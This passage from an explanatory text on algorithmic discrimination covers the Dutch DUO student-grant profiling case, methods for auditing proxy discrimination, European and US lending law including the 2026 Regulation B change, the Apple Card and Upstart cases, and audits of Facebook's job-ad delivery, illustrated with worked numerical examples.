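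The random samples did show whether the profile's inputs predicted misuse, which mattered more for a legal defence. They did not support education or age as predictors. Distance was linked to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017. Official answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, acknowledge that education type was therefore not a justified criterion. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority similarly found that DUO had based the risk factors on "experience and common sense", without objective justification.

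A respondent has to show that a practice is appropriate and necessary. Algorithm Audit's first report judged DUO's profiling effective overall, so DUO could argue that its checks caught more misuse than random ones would have. But that doesn't show that the profiling needed a criterion with no proven link to misuse. DUO had never investigated the profile for bias, either when designing it or in the years it was in use.

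### Repayment without individual proof

The minister told the Dutch House of Representatives in March 2024 that there had been indirect discrimination, and apologised on behalf of the cabinet. In October a court in Overijssel held that DUO had unlawfully obtained its evidence of fraud against one student. The government then chose to reverse all the decisions. LINDA.'s *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* puts the budget at €61 million for more than 10,000 current and former students, or about €6,000 each.

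The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) acknowledged in its letter to parliament that some of the money would go to people who had deliberately misused the grant. It called this undesirable but considered the evidence unlawfully obtained in every case. In a later letter, the ministry said that repayments began in September 2025 and recognised that students may have suffered further damage.

Because the government treated the method of selection as the defect, students didn't have to prove that the disparity had caused their own visits, the problem that defeated Robin Pocornie's claim against VU. If the groups were otherwise alike, a ratio of 6.2 would mean that about 84% of the visits to students with a non-European migration background were due to the disparity, since (6.2 − 1) / 6.2 ≈ 0.84. But no student could have shown whether her own visit was among them.

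DUO replaced the profile with random checks, which no longer exempt student houses. Whether Dutch authorities should profile people at all is still disputed. In its *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), the Staatscommissie, a state commission on discrimination, examines whether data-driven profiling suits a government that also wants to prevent discrimination.

### Unequal selection without any use of the trait

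An invented profile makes it easier to see what a proxy audit measures. It selects 50% of vocational students and 10% of all others, at random within each track. In group A, 60% of students are vocational; in group B, 20% are. With 1,000 students in each group, the result is:

| | Group A | Selected | Group B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational | 600 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Other | 400 | 40 | 800 | 80 |
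| All students | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 1,000 | 180 (18%) |

Members of group A are almost twice as likely to be selected. Yet both groups have a 50% chance of selection among vocational students and a 10% chance among other students. Once a student's track is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict selection. A regression that controls for track, the kind of evidence lenders like to present, would therefore estimate the effect of group membership as zero.

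As with the bank's deduction for part-time work, changing the trait alone would never change the outcome, but the agency still has to justify selecting by track. If track does not predict misuse, as DUO's samples suggested for education type, the agency cannot justify the 16-point gap.

### Three ways to look for a proxy

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes proxy capacity from proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected trait from an input, and proxy use is the extent to which that input drives the model's output. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, so it has proxy capacity, but a model that works from photographs need not use that information. The three common audit methods measure different mixtures of capacity and use.

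**Predicting the trait from the inputs.** The auditor gathers data on people whose trait is known, trains a second model to predict the trait from the profile's inputs, and tests it on people it has not seen. In the invented example, the best rule guesses "A" for vocational students and "B" for the rest. It is right for 1,400 of the 2,000 students (600 + 800), or 70%, compared with 50% for blind guessing. Track can therefore partly stand in for the group. The test does not show whether the profile uses track, because the result would be the same if the profile ignored it.

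**Measuring association and influence.** Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, combine capacity and use in one definition. They look for an intermediate result inside the program, which may be a single input or something that the program computes from several. The program makes proxy use of a trait if such a result is associated with the trait to at least a degree ε and influences the output to at least a degree δ. To measure influence, the auditor replaces one person's intermediate result with that of somebody drawn at random, leaves the rest of the calculation alone and counts how often the decision changes:

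influence = Pr[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ]

Here p₁ is the part of the program that computes the intermediate result, p₂ is the rest of the program, and x and x′ are two people drawn independently from the population.

In the example, suppose the profile gives each student a random number between 0 and 1. It selects vocational students with a number below 0.5 and other students with a number below 0.1. Replacing a student's track with that of a randomly chosen student changes it 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), and the change alters the decision only when the student's number lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the influence is 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.19. The association between track and group is about 0.07 on Datta and colleagues' scale, where 0 means that neither gives any information about the other and 1 means that each determines the other. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the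 thresholds, and no court has set any. Datta and colleagues leave it to people to decide whether a flagged use is acceptable.

An auditor can delete an input, retrain the model on the remaining inputs and compare the results. Without track as an input, the invented profile could only select students at random. With the same total of 520 selections, it would select 26% of each group, and the gap would disappear. The method is popular because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the auditor does need the training data and must know the protected trait of enough people to measure the gap.

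### How combinations escape

Each method can miss a proxy formed by a combination of inputs. Suppose that in group A every older student lives near home and every younger one lives far away, while in group B every older student lives far away and every younger one lives near home. If half of each group is older, then half of each group also lives near home, so neither age nor distance alone predicts a student's group, but the two together determine it. A profile that selects older students who live near home and younger students who live far away would select everyone in group A and no one in group B.

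An auditor who checks the inputs one at a time finds no association with the group. Her second model, which tries to predict the group from both inputs, also fails if it is an ordinary regression with one weight for age and one for distance. Both fitted weights come out at zero, so the model does no better than a guess that ignores the inputs. A more flexible model would succeed. A failed prediction is therefore weak evidence that no proxy exists, unless the auditor can show that her second model could have found one.

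The definition by Datta and colleagues covers this case because the program computes the combination as an intermediate result, which the auditor can test once she finds it. She can check every step in a short set of rules, but a large neural network has an enormous number of intermediate results, and a proxy may be spread over many of them.

Removing inputs one at a time can mislead an auditor when two inputs carry the same information. If the data also record each student's travel time to the parents' home, a model trained without distance can learn the same thing from travel time. The gap stays the same, and the auditor wrongly concludes that distance played no part. The same happens if she removes only travel time. She would have to remove both at once, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million possible sets to remove.

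DUO's profile was small enough to avoid most of this. It had four types of education, five age bands and nine distance bands, so the statistics office could report on all 180 combinations. Education and distance tended to raise the scores of students with a non-European migration background. In 2014, these students made up 63% of those at the lowest vocational levels and 13% of those at universities. They made up 42% of students living within a kilometre of their parents and 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age tended to lower their scores, because the profile gave more points to younger students and those with this background were older on average. Algorithm Audit found that the effect of age did not cancel the effect of the other two inputs.

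Pairing distance with type of education showed that distance hardly mattered at the lowest vocational levels, where 57.5% of the students living nearest their parents and 53.5% of those living farthest away had a non-European background. In every other type of education, the share changed with distance. An auditor who saw only the totals for distance would have assumed that distance worked as a proxy in every type of education.

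All of this depended on a statistics office that had data on the students' origins, and most deployers have no comparable source. Holstege and colleagues tested a method for deployers without such data. Their tool clusters people by the model's inputs to find groups for which the model's output differs sharply from the average, then checks the differences on data it has set aside. Among the 2014 students, it found a cluster in which the profile labelled 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. They then used the national statistics to estimate the share of students in each cluster with a non-European migration background, which was 41% in the high-risk cluster and 10% and 17% in the others.

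The tool's result was broadly correct, though this was an easy test. DUO's score was calculated from the same three inputs that defined the clusters, so some clusters were bound to score higher than others, and a statistically significant difference between them is not by itself evidence of a link to origin. The statistics office supplied the link to migration background. Holstege and colleagues say the tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination and offer it as a starting point for human experts. It is of little use to a deployer trying to rebut a presumption of discrimination.

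### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

DUO's selection was classed as indirect discrimination, which can be justified, although DUO turned out to have no justification. If using a proxy is direct discrimination, a deployer can almost never justify it. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that European law treats more algorithms as directly discriminatory than most scholars had assumed. Direct discrimination does not require intent, so a deployer cannot defend itself by showing that nobody meant to disadvantage women or an ethnic minority.

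They find two routes to direct discrimination in the case law. Under the first, a decision is directly discriminatory if a protected trait influenced the decision-maker's thinking, even unconsciously. It is unclear how a court would apply this to a model, which has no thoughts to examine. The second route concerns the criterion itself. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. A hiring model that deducts points for attending a women's college would be a similar case.

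Weerts and colleagues, who include the same three authors, turn this second route into a two-part test. The model must contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the trait, and it must apply that criterion or combination so that somebody is treated less favourably. Including combinations matters for learned models. In the example of age and distance, neither input alone is linked to the group, but the two together are linked to it perfectly. On this view, the profile would discriminate directly even if its developer had never noticed the link.

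The pregnancy criterion disadvantages only women, but DUO's inputs are much less closely tied to migration background. Even at the lowest vocational levels, more than a third of the students in 2014 did not have a non-European migration background. In the invented example, 75% of the vocational students belong to group A, which is a strong correlation, but 200 students from group B face the same treatment.

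The more traditional view is that a model that does not take the protected trait as an input will normally raise a question of indirect discrimination. Hacker (2018) takes this position in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* and expects direct discrimination by learned models to be rare. On this view, courts should decide at the justification stage whether a useful criterion with unequal effects is acceptable. If a strong enough correlation with the trait counted as direct discrimination, a deployer could be liable for an accurate model with no chance to defend its purpose. Courts would also have to decide how strong the correlation must be.

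Court of Justice rulings support both sides. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had demanded extra identification from a borrower because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin, because country of birth alone does not determine a person's ethnic origin. By that reasoning, type of education is hardly close enough to ethnicity either. But in *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach in a district where most residents were Roma. The Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons relating to the residents' ethnic origin. The district was an imperfect proxy for ethnicity, and the complainant herself was not Roma.

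These rulings can be reconciled if a weak correlation between the proxy and ethnicity is enough when the reason for using the proxy is ethnic, but an almost exact match is required when the reason is neutral. That test works for an electricity company whose managers can testify about their reasons. For a learned model, it is unclear what would count as the reason. Developers train the model to predict an outcome, and it may give weight to an input because the input carries information about the trait.

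Dutch guidance goes further than *Jyske Finans*. A decision tree for public authorities, *Leidt een risicoprofiel tot discriminatie op grond van ras of nationaliteit?*, lists birthplace, country of origin and some neutral-looking criteria among those that make a direct distinction by race in social protection. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that DUO's profiling discriminated by both race and socio-economic status. The socio-economic claim is harder to bring under Dutch equal treatment law, which doesn't protect type of education as such.

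Weerts and colleagues propose their test for finding violations and warn against using it to clear a model. A model can pass the test and still discriminate directly in other ways, including ways that courts have yet to define. A deployer that finds no inextricable link in its data has removed the clearest ground for a claim of direct discrimination, but it must still justify any remaining disparity.

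## Apple Card and Upstart: regression evidence on lending models

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they acquire during the marriage. A co-founder of Apple replied that he, too, had received much better terms than his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that approved applicants and set their terms, used a complex underwriting model. A customer service agent could not explain the difference in limits to the entrepreneur.

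New York's financial regulator investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women and found no violation. Unlike Robin Pocornie or the union in Danfoss, the regulator could obtain the deployer's records and data. Its main statistical tool was regression, a standard technique in American lending examinations.

### What the regulator examined

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes two tests. To test for disparate treatment, the Department read several thousand pages of records and interviewed witnesses. It found no policy of giving women lower credit limits and no other signs that the bank had judged women and men by different standards.

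To test for disparate impact, the Department's statisticians ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. They concluded that women and men "with equivalent credit characteristics" had similar outcomes. Because the data end at the first complaints, the bank could not have improved the result by changing its behaviour in response to them.

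The Department also asked the bank to explain its decision for each person who had complained to the regulator. The bank named factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. Spouses who shared their finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

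Within days, Goldman Sachs raised the credit limits of the two women from the Twitter exchange to match their husbands'. The increases show that the bank was willing to lend the women more than its model had first offered, but they aren't evidence of discrimination, since the publicity may explain them.

Outsiders cannot check the regression, because the Department published no coefficients, margins of error or list of the characteristics it held equal. "Outcomes" could mean approvals, credit limits or interest rates, and the complaints on Twitter were about limits. American card issuers generally may not ask applicants their sex, so an examiner usually has to estimate it, for example from first names. The Department did not explain how it had done so. The entrepreneur and his wife were presumably not in the data, because New York is not a community property state.

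### How a control can hide a gap or create one

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. For credit limits, it might take this form:

limit = a + b × woman + c × control + error

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and a control is a factor the examiner wants to hold equal, such as income. The coefficient b is the average difference in limits between women and men with the same value of the control. A negative b means that women get lower limits on average than comparable men, but the meaning of that result depends on which factors the examiner controls for.

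In a hypothetical group of 100 married couples, the spouses in each couple have the same income and are equally likely to repay. The mortgage is in the husband's name alone in 80 couples and in the wife's name alone in 20. A lender gives $15,000 to anyone with a mortgage in their own name and $5,000 to everyone else.

| | Mortgage in own name | No mortgage in own name | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
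| Men | 80 | 20 | $13,000 |
| Women | 20 | 80 | $7,000 |

Without a control, b is −$6,000. When the examiner controls for having a mortgage, b is zero, because women get the same limit as men with the same mortgage status. Women's limits are still $6,000 lower on average, even though women are, by assumption, just as safe to lend to. The regression no longer shows this gap because having a mortgage is correlated with sex.

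Controlling for a bank's internal score can hide even direct discrimination. Suppose the score includes a 40-point deduction for every woman, so a woman who would have had 640 gets 600. An examiner who controls for the score compares her with a man on 600, finds that they get the same credit limit and reports no gap.

Leaving out a relevant factor causes the opposite error. A second lender sets each limit at 20% of income, minus half of existing debt. Men and women have the same incomes, but the women owe $4,000 more on average. An examiner who controls for income but has no data on debt will estimate b at −$2,000, although the lender would give a man and a woman with the same income and debt the same limit.

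One formula covers both examples:

estimated gap = gap with the factor controlled + (effect of the factor on the limit) × (women's average − men's average)

The averages are for people who are alike in the other controls. For debt this gives 0 + (−0.5 × $4,000) = −$2,000, and for the mortgage 0 + $10,000 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −$6,000. An examiner cannot tell from the regression which control is legitimate. She needs repayment records to see whether people with more debt, or without a mortgage in their own name, default more often than otherwise similar people.

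Even a control variable that predicts repayment can result from earlier discrimination. The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged that income, assets and credit history "often reflect the nation's long history of racial and gender discrimination", but lenders may lawfully consider them.

Regression also reveals less about a model than about a loan officer. An officer who meets the applicant knows her sex and may act on it, so a gap that survives good controls is suspicious. If a model never receives sex, b must be zero when the examiner controls for every input and the regression equation fits the model well, just as controlling for track hid the gap in the invented student profile. If the equation fits badly, b may differ from zero even though the model ignores sex. The New York result's value as evidence about Goldman's model therefore depends on which of the model's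 inputs the Department did not control for.

### Why a model may be easier to investigate than a loan officer

An investigator can examine a model directly as well as run a regression on its past decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that, with suitable rules on record-keeping and access, discrimination should be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a person. A loan officer may lie about his reasons or not know them, and he can't review the same application again as if he had never seen it. The people who build a model must explicitly choose the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may use and the past cases it learns from. An investigator can inspect all of those choices and rerun the model.

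The choice of which outcome a model predicts is easy to overlook. A card issuer that trains its model to predict default will favour people who pay their bill in full every month. If it trains the model to predict profit instead, the same people may score badly because they pay no interest. If women pay in full more often, training on profit will lower their limits. An investigator who has the training data can retrain the model to predict default and count how many limits change, a test she couldn't run on a human credit manager.

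She can run it only if the deployer has kept the data and the old version of the model, and lets her use them. In the Apple Card investigation, the Department describes explanations from the bank and a regression on past decisions, but no experiments on the model itself.

In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) criticizes a simpler kind of inspection, in which a regulator checks that the list of inputs leaves out race and its obvious proxies. She simulated loan pricing with a machine-learning model and real mortgage data. So many inputs in the data are correlated with race that the model can still take race into account after it is removed. The proxy audits of the Dutch student-grant profile ran into the same difficulty with only three inputs.

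Gillis also points out that giving a model the protected trait can reduce disparities. Suppose a group of people with interrupted credit histories has equal numbers of men and women, and 20% of the men and 10% of the women default. A model without sex as an input predicts a 15% default risk for everyone in the group, which overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. The lender could prove that sex was not an input, but including it would make the women better off.

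Gillis concludes that regulators should examine the prices a model produces for different groups. Kleinberg and colleagues could agree, because an investigator who can rerun a model can also measure its outcomes for any set of applicants. But Gillis's argument is a strong objection to treating a lender's input list as proof.

### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart, an online consumer lender, let outsiders test its model's outcomes. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, had objected to its use of unconventional inputs, such as an applicant's education. In December 2020 the three agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as independent monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the monitor was to determine whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected class and, if so, look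 for less discriminatory alternatives that kept the model's predictiveness.

The monitor first tested for proxies and found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for a protected trait. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) called this a key finding because of the dispute over education, but added that such tests cannot rule out that several inputs together act as a proxy. The monitor also found no disparities in pricing, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024).

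In its second report, however, Relman Colfax found that the model approved Black applicants less often than non-Hispanic white applicants, and it considered the gap statistically and practically significant. Unlike the usual regression, this comparison did not control for creditworthiness. The monitor did not treat the gap as a violation in itself, since differences in ability to repay might explain all of it. Under its method, a lender with a gap this large must investigate whether a fairer model would serve it comparably well.

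Searching for alternatives first avoids the argument about which controls are legitimate. If having a mortgage in one's own name does not predict repayment, the search will show that a lender can drop it and lose nothing.

Relman Colfax did such a search in its third report and found what it believed would have been a viable alternative with smaller disparities for Black applicants. Upstart had updated its model before Relman Colfax finished the analysis, so the firm recommended that Upstart apply the method to its current and future models instead of adopting that alternative.

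Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one because it believed an alternative chosen this way would make its models unacceptably less accurate. It proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities in approvals, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The parties were still at an impasse when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Upstart had earlier called the gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

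### How a lender searches for a fairer model

The search relies on the fact that many different models predict repayment about equally well. A developer who changes the inputs, the weighting of past cases or the settings of the training process gets a slightly different model each time, and these models can differ much more in whom they approve than in how accurate they are. The developer can also search deliberately by training the model to minimise

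prediction error + λ × approval gap

where λ sets how much weight the gap gets. At λ = 0 the model pursues accuracy alone. The developer raises λ step by step and tests each model on applicants it has not seen. The developer needs to know or estimate race to measure the gap during training, but the finished model does not need it as an input.

An invented search, in which every model approves the same number of applicants, might look like this:

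| Model | Defaults per 100 loans | Approval gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Current model (λ = 0) | 10.0 | 15 |
| Alternative A | 10.1 | 12 |
| Alternative B | 10.4 | 9 |
| Alternative C | 11.5 | 5 |

Upstart and its monitor, Relman Colfax, disagreed about where in such a table a model stops being comparable. According to the final report, the monitor's third report had recommended an approach that accounts for uncertainty in how any model will perform. If the lender measured the current model's default rate on 10,000 loans, chance could move that rate by about 0.6 percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). Alternative B's default rate of 10.4% falls within that margin, so B would count as comparable under this approach.

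The lender can reply that a difference too small to detect reliably may still be real. On 10,000 loans of $10,000 each, 0.4 more defaults per 100 means 40 more defaults and up to $400,000 in lost principal. With a test of only 1,000 loans, the margin grows to about 1.9 defaults per 100, and even alternative C passes. Under a rule based only on statistical uncertainty, a lender with poor data would therefore have to accept alternatives that a lender with good data could reject. But a lender that rejects every alternative with any measured loss would also have to reject A, over a difference that might reverse next year.

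The old federal standard allowed a practice with unequal effects if it met a legitimate business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less unequal effects. This wording did not settle the disagreement, because the monitor emphasises "reasonably", while a lender in Upstart's position would emphasise "as well".

Neither side can fully test an alternative on old data, because a lender has repayment records only for the people it approved. If alternative B approves 300 applicants whom the current model would have refused, both sides have to estimate their repayment until somebody lends to them.

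### Who should have to search

US employment law requires plaintiffs to identify a fairer alternative. A rejected borrower would struggle to do this, because she would have to build a competing model without ever having seen the lender's training data. The lender has the data, staff and computers, and it usually trains many candidate models before choosing one. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law should make companies that use such models in lending, housing and employment responsible for searching for fairer ones. The European necessity test already tends to place this duty on the company.

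Lenders can fairly object to an unlimited duty to search for less discriminatory models, because a search that finds nothing does not prove that no better model exists, and a critic can always ask for another attempt. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) analyze the limits of such searches mathematically and find that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm works if the models cannot be compared on fresh data. With hindsight, somebody can always construct a rule that would have treated last year's applicants more accurately and more equally, but it may fail on next year's. They conclude that the legal test has to be whether a search was reasonable. They also find that searching is computationally easier in practice than the worst case suggests.

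*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an outsider could check whether a fairer model exists using little data and compute. It derives a formula for the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its disparity. A claimant trains a few small models on a small sample of the data, fits the formula to them and extrapolates to the large model in dispute. If that model's disparity is larger than the formula predicts for its accuracy, a fairer model of similar accuracy should exist.

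The claimant still needs a sample of the lender's data, which she may get only through a court order. The formula also covers only one measure of disparity (the difference in approval rates) and one of accuracy, and a lender could object that it cannot adopt an extrapolated model. The method is more promising as a way to shift the burden. If a claimant can show that a better model probably exists, a court could fairly ask the lender to look for it.

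### Regulation B without the effects test

In April 2026 the federal government removed the legal rule that had made such searches important for most consumer credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and other traits, and Regulation B sets out how it applies. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", the lending version of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces that statement with one that the Act provides for no such test. The change took effect on 21 July.

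The Bureau's argument is mainly about the credit statute's wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. The Bureau finds no such language in the credit statute and considers committee reports from the 1970s too weak a basis for disparate-impact claims. Opponents replied that the Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in the ruling that created disparate-impact liability, and that Congress borrowed the phrase for the credit statute soon afterwards. Two federal appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute and two more had assumed they were possible, though the Bureau is right that none of them analysed the text closely.

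The new official commentary permits neutral criteria unless they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected trait. A lender that scores applicants on attendance at a women's college in order to turn women away is still breaking the law. But the commentary appears to exempt a bank whose model learns from card payments to treat women worse without anyone at the bank planning it, even if the model relies on those payments precisely because they reveal sex. On Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth's account, direct discrimination in European law requires no intent.

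The case is harder when a bank finds the proxy in its own audit but keeps the model because it is profitable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about state employment, the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts apply that reading to the commentary, the bank's knowledge of the proxy would not be enough. If they don't, the audit could be the best evidence against the bank, and a cautious lender might prefer not to conduct one. Lenders asked the CFPB to clarify that they may still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined.

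The Bureau also left the courts to decide whether statistical disparities alone can establish disparate treatment, so a regression could still be circumstantial evidence of intent. But the commentary retains the statement that scoring systems generally treat applicants objectively and "thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". The Bureau deleted the old version's warning that neutral factors in such systems could still be challenged under the effects test. The remaining text comes close to inferring fair treatment from clean inputs, which Gillis criticises.

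Upstart's approval gap and the monitor's probable way to reduce it could together have supported a claim under the old regulation, but the new one requires showing that Upstart intended the gap.

Federal agencies had already stopped looking for such cases. The Bureau told Congress in the spring of 2026 that it was searching for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims. Direct evidence means something like an email or a written policy, which is unlikely to exist for rules that a model learned from data.

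### State law and the lawsuits

The effects test still applies outside the credit statute. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own disparate-impact rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would keep enforcing state and federal civil rights protections, including in lending. A lender operating nationally may therefore still have to test its model's outcomes.

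Lenders are contesting the state rules too. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which it says pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The Bureau made the same objection to the effects test. The objection has some force against a lender that adjusts individual decisions by race to even out the totals, but less against one that chooses between two models, neither of which receives race, and applies the chosen model to everybody. The second lender does still consult racial data when it chooses.

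Two lawsuits challenge the federal rule. Fair housing groups and two compliance firms filed the first in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, arguing that the rule was arbitrary, contrary to law and beyond the Bureau's authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect (National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws*). Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB* lists BLDS among the plaintiffs and Relman Colfax as co-counsel. Both firms worked on the Upstart monitorship and have professional experience of what the effects test can uncover. Compliance firms also stand to lose business without the test.

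The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The judges do not have to defer to the Bureau's reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts must decide for themselves what a statute means. For the same reason, a borrower can still argue in her own case that the Act covers discriminatory effects, whatever the regulation now states.

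## Facebook job advertisements: a presumption Meta did not rebut

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's way of showing job advertisements on Facebook was prohibited indirect discrimination on grounds of gender. Meta had both built and used the model, so it could not blame a vendor. The Institute had earlier accepted VU Amsterdam's defence of its exam software because of evidence about one person's experience. That kind of evidence would not have answered the complaint against Meta, because two organisations were challenging the whole system.

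### How an ad finds its viewers

An advertiser on Facebook supplies a text and a picture, sets a budget and chooses an audience, such as all adults in the Netherlands. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Whenever it has space to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that user, usually placing the bids itself on the advertisers' behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing ads:

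total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad.

Suppose a garage bids $1.50 per click on an ad for a mechanic's job. From past clicks, the model predicts that a typical man in the audience has a 2% chance of clicking and a typical woman a 1% chance. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 3 cents in an auction to reach the man and 1.5 cents in an auction to reach the woman. If a rival ad of the same quality is worth 2 cents for everybody, the garage's ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman, so even the women who would have clicked never see it. Real bids and predictions vary between users, so the split is rarely total, but an auction can turn a modest difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees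 the ad.

The garage did not target its ad by sex. The model doesn't need a field for sex either, because the pages a user follows and the ads she has clicked on can carry the same information. If the model's prediction for women is too low, few women see the ad and few click on it, so the model gets little data to correct the prediction.

### Audits with purchased ads

Outsiders cannot inspect Facebook's ad delivery system, but they can buy ads and see the delivery figures that Facebook gives every advertiser. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent over $8,500 on ads, aiming different job ads at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people reached were 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

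Facebook was probably classifying ad pictures automatically and predicting from the start who would be interested, rather than starting out neutral and following the reactions of the first people who saw an ad. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads to significantly different audiences, even though viewers could not react differently to pictures that looked the same.

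Competition between advertisers can also skew delivery. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience ranged from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones, apparently because other advertisers were bidding more to reach women. This competition could explain a moderate skew towards men in a low-budget campaign, but not why two job ads with the same budget and targeting skew in opposite directions.

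Journalists later found the same pattern in Europe. They bought ads in France, Germany, Poland, Switzerland and Spain, and in every country Facebook showed childcare jobs almost exclusively to women, according to Journalismfund Europe's *Automated discrimination*. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* reports that an ad for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women.

A platform could still reply that more men than women are qualified to drive trucks. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested that defence by running pairs of ads at the same time for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differed in gender balance. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. If Facebook selected viewers by qualification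 alone, both ads should have reached about the same proportion of women.

The researchers repeated the test three times for each of three occupations (drivers, software engineers and sales staff). On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, with more women seeing the ad from the employer or industry that already had more women. The gap narrowed but did not disappear when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of people likely to apply, so the advertiser's choice of goal explains only part of the skew.

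The same ads on LinkedIn produced one significant difference in nine comparisons. LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex, so the researchers uploaded only male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and only female voters from the other half, and inferred sex from location. They tested each difference with

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where s₁ and s₂ are the proportions of women for the two ads, s is the proportion for both together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions (times the ad appeared). A Z beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 49.2% of 474 impressions for Domino's and 54.5% of 426 for Instacart, which gives a Z of about 1.6 in size. With so few impressions, the test would miss most differences smaller than about six points, so LinkedIn's result is weak evidence of equal treatment. The one significant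 difference is weak evidence against it, because nine independent tests at this level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### Global Witness's experiments

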